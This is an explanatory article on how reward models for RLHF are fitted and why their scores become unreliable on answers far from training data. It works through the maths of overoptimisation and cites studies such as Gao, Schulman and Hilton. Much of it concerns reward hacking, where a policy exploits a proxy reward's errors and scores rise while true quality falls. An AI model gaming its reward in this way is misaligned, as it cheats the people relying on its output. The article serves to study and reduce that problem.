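# Reward models and unseen answers: why a learned reward must score text far outside its training data

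## What a reward model is and how it is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that should be higher for answers people would judge to be better. Developers fit it to people's judgements of sample answers and then use its scores to train or steer a language model. Training with these scores is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model can write any text, and the reward model has to score whatever it writes sensibly, although people have judged only a small sample.

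*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method on Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats the recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as canonical.

### Tokens, answers and policies

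Language models handle text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. For example, "learning" may be a single token, or it may be split into "learn" and "-ing". A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. "Answer" here means the whole text written in reply to one prompt, which papers also call a response, completion or output.

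The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt and y for an answer of m tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁).

A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.18. The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions. Here each action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language model that developers are training or steering. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that these token probabilities are usually above zero. A string of gibberish therefore has some probability under almost any policy, though an extremely small one.

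### Why people compare answers, and why a model then replaces them

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict the next token of existing documents. Answering well is a different goal, and for many tasks nobody can write it down as a formula. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the example of a user who wants a funny reply. People can still recognise a good answer when they read one, so developers collect human judgements of answers.

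The obvious way would be to ask for marks out of ten. But a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao puts it, and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. Chaudhari and colleagues add that marks take more effort and come out less consistent, whereas in a comparison the other answer serves as a baseline. They also count the yield: a ranking of N answers contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons but only four marks. (The six are not independent pieces of evidence, since they all follow from one ranking.)

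A comparison used as a training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, the other advises saying "you were busy", and the label marks the first as better. The label is only relative. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is less wrong.

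Labels are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers trained their labellers closely, yet agreed with them on 77% of a sample of comparisons and with one another on 73%.

People cannot supply the judgements during training because reinforcement learning needs too many of them. Christiano and colleagues trained systems that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked people about less than 1% of it, in comparisons of one- to two-second clips that took three to five seconds each, and fitted a model to judge the rest. Text takes longer to judge than a clip, and the data is expensive. Lambert describes a data contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Once fitted, a reward model scores an answer in a single pass through the network. It also turns pairwise comparisons into the numerical score that a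 reinforcement-learning algorithm needs for each answer.

This arrangement is a bet that a reward model's errors on new cases will shrink faster per labelled example than a policy's would. Chaudhari and colleagues expect this because judging is easier to learn than writing.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn labels into scores, developers assume a relation between the two. Nearly all of them use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a and r(b) for the score of answer b, both to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model is

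P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. The formula can also be derived by modeling a fallible judge. Suppose each answer has a true worth, the judge perceives it with a random error, and the judge picks whichever answer seems better. Zeng and colleagues explain that if the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the judge's choices follow the formula exactly.

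Training adjusts the network so that the labels people gave become as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

with the natural logarithm, and the training program averages it over the comparisons. Take a preferred answer that scores 2.0 and a rejected one that scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the predicted probability of the human's choice is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. The table sets that case beside three others.

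| Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 102.0 | 100.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

Each training step pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the correct ranking, so pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. This factor is 0.18 in the first row and 0.82 in the last.

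In the second row, adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Zhao proves more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes no prediction. So if an answer to one prompt scores 2.0 and an answer to another scores 0.5, the scores don't show that the first answer is better. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the average for the untrained policy's answers to zero.

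A comparison between two competent answers gives direct information about the difference between their scores, but not about how far below them a page of nonsense should score. The network's score for the nonsense depends on how the network happens to generalise.

The network itself is usually a language model with one part replaced. Developers remove the layer that produces next-token probabilities and attach a layer that returns a single number, which gives a scalar reward model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe: the program reads the number at the last token of the answer, discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on a fixed dataset whose labels come from people, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both. Starting from a language model means that the network can already represent what the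 text is about before it meets its first comparison. (Other designs compute the reward from a language model's own probabilities or have the model write out its verdict.)

The Bradley–Terry model is used for convenience, and Zhao says explicitly that using it does not mean claiming that human values are really a single number. It cannot represent circular preferences, and it treats raters who disagree as one average rater. It also implies that people almost never err when the gap in scores is large, which is false of tired people. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human had answered at random.

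### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the language model on example answers, often written by people. They then sample answers from the fine-tuned model, collect comparisons between them, fit the reward model to those comparisons, and optimise the policy against the reward model's scores. The reference policy is the fine-tuned model before this last step.

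In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the quantity to maximise for each answer is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

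where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the price of moving. Averaged over the answers that the policy writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. Suppose that only two answers exist and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero.

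Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers from drifting too far from those in the reward model's training data. The second reason implies that the scores are less reliable for answers far from that data.

Zhao derives the best possible policy for this objective, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the two earlier answers, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, start out equally likely. With β = 0.5, the better one becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁵, more than three million. The same multiplication applies to every string the reference policy could produce, so one mistaken high score can make a very rare string common. No computer can go through all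 those strings, so practical algorithms only approximate the ideal policy from samples. The reward model still has to score whatever the policy writes at each stage of training, and those scores change what the policy writes next.

Stiennon and colleagues showed that the pipeline works by training policies to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on example summaries. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered the preference rate for the feedback-trained policies by only about five percentage points.

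### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without training the policy at all. The software draws n answers to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each and keeps the highest. The conventional formula for how far this moves the distribution of answers is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of four samples gives a divergence of about 0.64 nats from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues increased the number of samples from 1,000 to 60,000, which raised the divergence from about 6 nats to about 10. It grows slowly because the reference policy still writes every candidate.

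Best-of-n is the milder test of the reward model in one respect, because the policy that writes the answers doesn't change. But best-of-n keeps only the top-scoring answer, so the reward model has to order the highest-scoring answers correctly. With n = 1,000, a kind of answer that the reference policy writes once in a thousand attempts will appear in about 63% of batches, and if the reward model overrates that kind, best-of-n will select it.

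### Proxy reward, gold reward and answers outside the data

Both uses raise the score of a fitted model, but developers want to raise the quality that people would see. Researchers call the model's score the proxy reward. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they fitted smaller proxy models to most of these. They could then compute both rewards for any answer. If optimisation goes on long enough, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. This set-up measures how well a proxy tracks its gold model, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the two share. The gold model is also a network fitted to human comparisons, so its scores can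 differ from what people would say.

In an experiment of this type from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons and labelled these with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used the fitted proxies to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts absent from the training data, more than a million answers in total. These answers at least came from the same language model as the training answers, which is not guaranteed when a reward model scores answers from a policy in the middle of reinforcement learning.

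A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, but its users need it to score other answers. Some of those will be on topic and well written but slightly wrong; others will ignore the prompt or not be language at all. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that many different scoring functions can fit the same training data perfectly and give different scores everywhere else. Developers therefore need to know what makes a reward model's scores right on answers that nobody compared, and how far they can rely on those scores.

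## Why training data cover almost none of the answers that can be written

Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹¹, different strings of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Aouad and colleagues used 300,000 comparisons, which contain 600,000 answers. Even if all of those answers were different 100-token strings, they would be about one in 10⁵⁰⁵ of the strings of that length the policy could write.

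### How many answers a policy is likely to write

Almost all of the 10⁵¹¹ strings are noise that nobody will ever sample, so a fairer count includes only the tokens that could plausibly come next. With just two such tokens at each position, there are still 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible 100-token answers to a single prompt.

Two is a guess, but researchers have since measured the real number. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compute a branching factor from the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. A model that always chose evenly among B tokens would have a branching factor of B. Raising the branching factor to the power of 100 gives the effective number of 100-token answers to one prompt.

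| Task and model | Branching factor | Effective number of 100-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Story writing, after pre-training only | 4.05 | 10⁶¹ |
| Story writing, after fine-tuning on example answers | 2.35 | 10³⁷ |
| Story writing, after further training on preferences | 2.17 | 10³⁴ |
| Science and mathematics exam questions, six models | 1.23 to 1.35 | 10⁹ to 10¹³ |

Two choices per token is about right for a story from a trained policy but too many for an exam question. Part of the gap comes from the sampling settings, which favoured likely tokens more strongly on the exam questions. Even the smallest figure in the table, a billion answers to one question, is more than a thousand times the size of the whole comparison set. Worked solutions are also much longer than 100 tokens, and at 1.23 choices per token, a 500-token solution has about 10⁴⁵ versions.

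These figures describe ordinary conditions, and they leave out rare answers because Yang and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens before sampling. When they replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell as the model continued writing. An odd prompt or opening can therefore lead to a much wider range of answers than the table shows.

Many of the 10³⁰ answers are paraphrases of one another, and a reward model that treats paraphrases alike doesn't need a comparison for each. Still, there are too many answers for a reward model to work by memorization. It has to infer nearly every score from training answers that resemble the new one in some respect, and the comparisons only partly determine which respects matter.

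### Many score functions fit the same data

Chaudhari and colleagues express the shortage as two ratios. They imagine a dataset of every prompt and every answer that a language model could meet, and set the collected judgements against it:

κ (context coverage) = prompts in the collected data / possible prompts

ρ (output coverage) = answers in the collected data / possible answers to those prompts

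For 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens, κ is about 10⁻²⁵². For 600 answers of 100 tokens to one prompt, ρ is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁸.

To isolate the effect of coverage, they then make two idealized assumptions, that the judgements reveal the true reward exactly and that the network is flexible enough to reproduce it on every judged answer. Finding the reward is then a regression, like drawing a curve through known points, but with far too few points to determine the curve. Almost all of the functions that pass through every point are wrong elsewhere. The errors can arise because nobody sampled prompts of a certain kind, or because the language model that supplied the training answers never gave a certain kind of answer to a familiar prompt.

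Suppose a score depends only on accuracy, a, and brevity, b, so that r = w₁a + w₂b. In every comparison the better answer is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, and raters choose it 82% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 1.5, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 1.5. Weights of (1.5, 0), which reward only accuracy, therefore fit the data as well as weights of (0, 1.5), which reward only brevity.

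Suppose an accurate, long answer is one unit ahead on accuracy, and an inaccurate, short answer is one unit ahead on brevity. The first pair of weights scores the accurate answer 1.5 higher, and the second scores it 1.5 lower. A million more comparisons of the original kind would not show which pair is right, but a modest number in which accuracy and brevity conflict would.

The coverage ratios alone don't show that a reward model will fail. They give a page of noise the same weight as a likely answer, and "almost all functions" includes many that no training run would reach. Image classifiers also train on a tiny share of the possible arrangements of pixels, and they work. Chaudhari and colleagues say that performance depends on both the ratios and the network's ability to generalise. The ratios do show that something other than the comparisons must largely determine how the model scores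 unseen answers.

### When no comparison links two kinds of answer

Statisticians describe a set of comparisons as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that such data determine the items' scores, up to one constant added to all of them, only if the graph is connected. If the graph splits into separate groups, all the scores in one group can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the predicted probabilities for any pair that was compared. A group of nonsense answers that nobody compared with sensible ones could therefore score anywhere relative to them.

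Weak links between items also leave a lot of uncertainty about their scores. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats each comparison as an electrical wire with a resistance of one unit. The main term in its bound on the error in a score difference grows with the square root of the resistance between the two items. Four direct comparisons of the same two items act as parallel wires and have a resistance of a quarter. A chain of four comparisons through three intermediate items has a resistance of four, so the term is four times as large as it is for the four direct comparisons. If no chain of comparisons connects two items, the resistance between them is infinite.

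Lester Ford proved in 1957 that every item has a finite score only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Comparisons can connect all the items without meeting this condition. An item that loses every comparison, for example, has no finite best-fitting score, because the fit keeps improving as its score falls. So if developers added gibberish to the data and it always lost, they could tell from the labels that it belongs lower, but not how much lower. Its final score would depend on the network, the length of training and any penalty on extreme values.

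Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers collecting preference data usually compare each answer only once, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons and the graph of comparisons consists of isolated pairs. They contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which drew on 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot. That was enough to estimate one score for each chatbot. It would be impossible to estimate a separate score for each of 600,000 answers from 300,000 isolated pairs.

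Reward models use features of the text to score answers missing from their training data. Sun and colleagues compare this to a sports analyst rating a new team by its players and funding before it has played a match. A reward model applies the same function to the network's internal representation of each answer, a long list of numbers, to compute its score. Comparing two answers therefore also provides information about others that share their features. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that barely more than one comparison per feature might be enough if the true reward were a weighted sum of known features and each comparison stated how strongly one option is better. It adds that real datasets need many more because nobody knows whether the reward has that form or which comparisons to choose.

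Shared features let a reward model apply what it learns from one pair to other answers, but it learns only about features that differ within a pair. Suppose the score is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃, where f₃ records whether the text is language at all. The loss depends on the difference between two scores, in which the third term is w₃ × (f₃ of the first answer − f₃ of the second). If both answers in every comparison are language, that term is always zero, so training never changes w₃ from its initial value. Features in a real network share weights, so training on other distinctions will also move the score of gibberish, but no label determines the direction.

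### What pre-training supplies

Developers build the reward model from a language model, so it starts with what that model learned in pre-training. To predict the next token across a huge body of text, a network has to distinguish topics, languages, tones and registers, and it comes to represent paraphrases in similar ways. Training on a comparison between two apologies to a professor therefore also changes the scores of many apologies that nobody judged. Chaudhari and colleagues consider pre-training necessary because each input is a whole text, and the space of texts is too complex to learn from feedback alone.

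In practice, reward models can still judge unfamiliar text, but less accurately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of this. In one, a reward model picked the better answer 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and answers, where guessing would give 50%. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered the figure to 70.29%, and replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.69%. In another test, a model trained to judge steps in mathematics problems also did well in physics and chemistry, but much worse in psychology and history.

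Pre-training also gives reward models unintended preferences among answers that their training data don't cover. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined a complete set of answers by restricting them to one token. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and ten leading reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma each scored about 256,000 tokens. Two models from the same developer differed in which tokens they ranked highest and lowest. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and much of its bottom group was fragments of computer code.

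Across the ten models, position on a public leaderboard explained most of the similarity between rankings, and the base model had a small additional effect. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and in some of the models this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. How often a word occurs in English has little to do with whether it is a good answer, so Christian and colleagues suspect that this preference carried over from pre-training.

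Two released reward models can differ in both their preference data and their base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) separates the effects of the two. It finds consistent differences in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and the same differences in the base models' token probabilities. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. This is what we would expect if the preference data leave some scores undetermined and the base model determines them.

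### Large shifts and misleading features: the 2023 tests

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran the most systematic early test of what reward models learn. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on one dataset of each pair and tested it on the other. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model with 30 billion parameters, so the percentages they reported are out of date.

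In some pairs, the training and test tasks were far apart. After training on answers to Python programming tasks, the model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, which was 87% of the accuracy it could reach if trained on history directly. Training on ordinary Python also gave it 96% of the attainable accuracy on a version of the language with altered rules. This could mean that the model had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction, whatever the subject.

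Other pairs tested that conclusion by separating instruction-following from things that usually accompany it. One prompt, simplified here, is a request for an animal that barks, which forbids capital letters but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions gave higher scores to disobedient answers when the prompt offered such a reward. It also gave higher scores to correct answers when the instruction was to give a wrong one. In another pair, which resembles the example of accuracy and brevity, the preferred answers were always shorter in training and always longer in the test. It is one of the 15 shifts that Clymer and colleagues selected partly because standard fine-tuning performed badly on them.

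One crude rule, which needs no preference data, is to choose whichever answer is more predictable to the original language model. The trained model's choice matched this rule's on 70% of test examples and the correct label on only 66%. The trained model also tended to be more accurate on datasets where the rule was more accurate (a correlation of 0.7).

Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model rewarded predictable answers because fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in pre-training text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they call their evidence for this weak. The model may also have learned to reward predictability because predictable answers were usually better in training. If so, it should have copied the mistakes of a rule that favors predictable answers most often where that rule had worked best in training, but that link was weak (0.2).

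Larger models did better on the distant subjects but, on average, no better on the pairs designed to separate features. Methods that read a judgement from the network's internal activations helped somewhat, but the best of them scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hard shifts. The tests measured average accuracy, but Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model used for training must also be reliable in the worst case, because the policy may learn to exploit its errors.

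### Four kinds of answer

Whether a reward model is likely to misscore a new answer depends on how that answer differs from those in the comparisons. The table sorts answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Place in typical comparison data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Air scatters blue light more than red light | Nearly all of the data |
| Near miss | The same explanation, with red and blue exchanged | Few, and raters may overlook the error |
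| Off-topic answer | A clear recipe for bread | Almost none, because the sampled policy rarely writes one |
| Text that is not language | Code fragments, repeated symbols and broken words | Almost none, for the same reason |

Nearly all of the 10⁵¹¹ strings belong in the last row, and a policy in normal use writes almost none of them. The bread recipe would be an ordinary answer to another prompt, so a reader needs the prompt to see that it is bad here. When both answers in every comparison address their prompt, any reward for relevance cancels out of the loss, just as any reward for being language does.

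Reward models can also have trouble with near misses, answers that are only slightly wrong. Zhao warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn preferences about format or refusals without learning to judge subtle differences in truthfulness. Pre-training also tends to give a near miss and the correct answer similar representations, because they share almost every feature. This similarity lets one comparison inform the scores of many paraphrases, but it makes it harder to give a low score to an answer with one wrong word.

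## How optimisation finds the answers that are scored wrongly

Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad answer, which the reference policy writes once in a thousand attempts. Only about 0.2% of the pairs drawn from that policy contain one bad answer and one ordinary one, so a reward model that ranked every other pair correctly would still be about 99.8% accurate on these pairs. Optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more common, including the overrated ones.

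### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. For a single prompt, write r̂(y) for the proxy reward of answer y. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r̂(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where both sums run over all possible answers. Since r̂(y) equals β log e^(r̂(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

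J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r̂(y)/β))].

The products π_ref(y) e^(r̂(y)/β) generally don't add up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

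Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r̂/β) as the evidence, so a mistaken score counts as evidence just as much as a correct one.

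In the earlier example of a reward model with one bad kind of answer, suppose 99.9% of the reference policy's answers are acceptable, with true and proxy rewards of 1. The other 0.1% are bad, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 5. At β = 1, the acceptable answers have a total weight of 0.999 × e¹ = 2.72 and the bad ones 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.148, so the bad share is 0.148 / 2.86, or about 5%. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.999 × e² = 7.4 and 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 22.0, and the bad share is 75%.

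| Price of moving, β | Share of bad answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 6.9 |

The bad answers take over quite suddenly. They make up half of the total when the score gap divided by β equals the logarithm of the original odds against them, which here means 4/β = log 999, or β = 0.58. More generally, an overrated kind of answer with reference probability q takes over once its score exceeds the others by about β log(1/q). Being rare offers limited protection because this threshold grows only logarithmically as q shrinks. If the reference policy writes some kind of answer with probability 10⁻³⁰, an excess score of 6.9 is enough at β = 0.1.

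Underrating answers does far less harm than overrating them, though a test of average accuracy counts both errors equally. If the reward model had underrated the 0.1% by four points instead, the policy at β = 0.5 would almost never write those answers, and it would still have the other 99.9% to choose from.

### Best-of-n and the winner's curse

With best-of-n, the chance of selecting a bad answer from the same mixture is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000. The size of the error doesn't matter, because a score of 1.01 beats answers scored 1 just as a score of 5 does. But best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, whereas the exponential formula has no fixed limit. A string that the reference policy writes with probability 10⁻³⁰ therefore stays practically impossible under best-of-n at n = 1,000.

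The answer with the highest score has often been scored too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

A real reward model is also useful over most of its range, so optimisation usually helps before it harms. Suppose that the acceptable answers vary in quality from 0 to 1, and that the reward model ranks them perfectly but places the same 0.1% of worthless answers above them all. A single sample then has an average true quality of 0.50. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples raises the average to 0.93, and it peaks at 0.94 with 31 samples. With 1,000 samples it falls to 0.37, which is worse than not selecting at all, although the average proxy reward has risen at every step.

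Khalaf and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, which best-of-n meets, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from overoptimisation when n is large, unless the selection rule is pessimistic about uncertain scores.

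### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models in 2022. They used their gold model in place of people, and took prompts and models from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. For each pair of sampled answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as better, without adding noise. They held back a tenth of the comparisons for validation and fitted proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies that scored near chance. Then they optimised a policy against each remaining proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

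Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted were

- best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the later losses reduce it.

The gain peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = a/2b, and the gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

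Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

**Size of the reward model.** With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and reward models trained on 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of reward model parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted all the reward models, and only *b* changed, falling as the models grew.

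Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since found that the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

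**Size of the policy.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same, so the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model noticeably sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

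Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain or loss in gold reward. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

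Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained.

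Why does the gold reward fall, rather than just rise more slowly? Noise alone would not do it. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward is normally distributed too, the expected gold reward rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

for each point of proxy reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real, and the gold reward never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training distribution, where the relation between proxy and gold weakens. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

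Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy's own probabilities to the comparisons, so the policy serves as an implicit reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With a loose constraint, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

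Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the loss leaves unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data consist of two comparisons between the first and second, with opposite results. The loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does a policy that always writes the third answer, which nobody judged.

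### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

In the worked example, the reward model's error looks small on the reference policy's answers and large on the optimised policy's. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how much it can grow:

average error under the new policy ≤ C × typical error on the training distribution.

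The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward. C is the root-mean-square, over the training distribution, of an answer's new probability divided by its old one. It equals 1 if the policy is unchanged. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, the typical error in the example is 0.16. At β = 1, C is 1.9, the bound is 0.30 and the actual error is 0.26. At β = 0.5, C is 23.7, and the bound and the actual error are both about 3.7. The bound is useful only if C is fairly small, and C can be very large when the policy favours answers that almost never appear in the training data.

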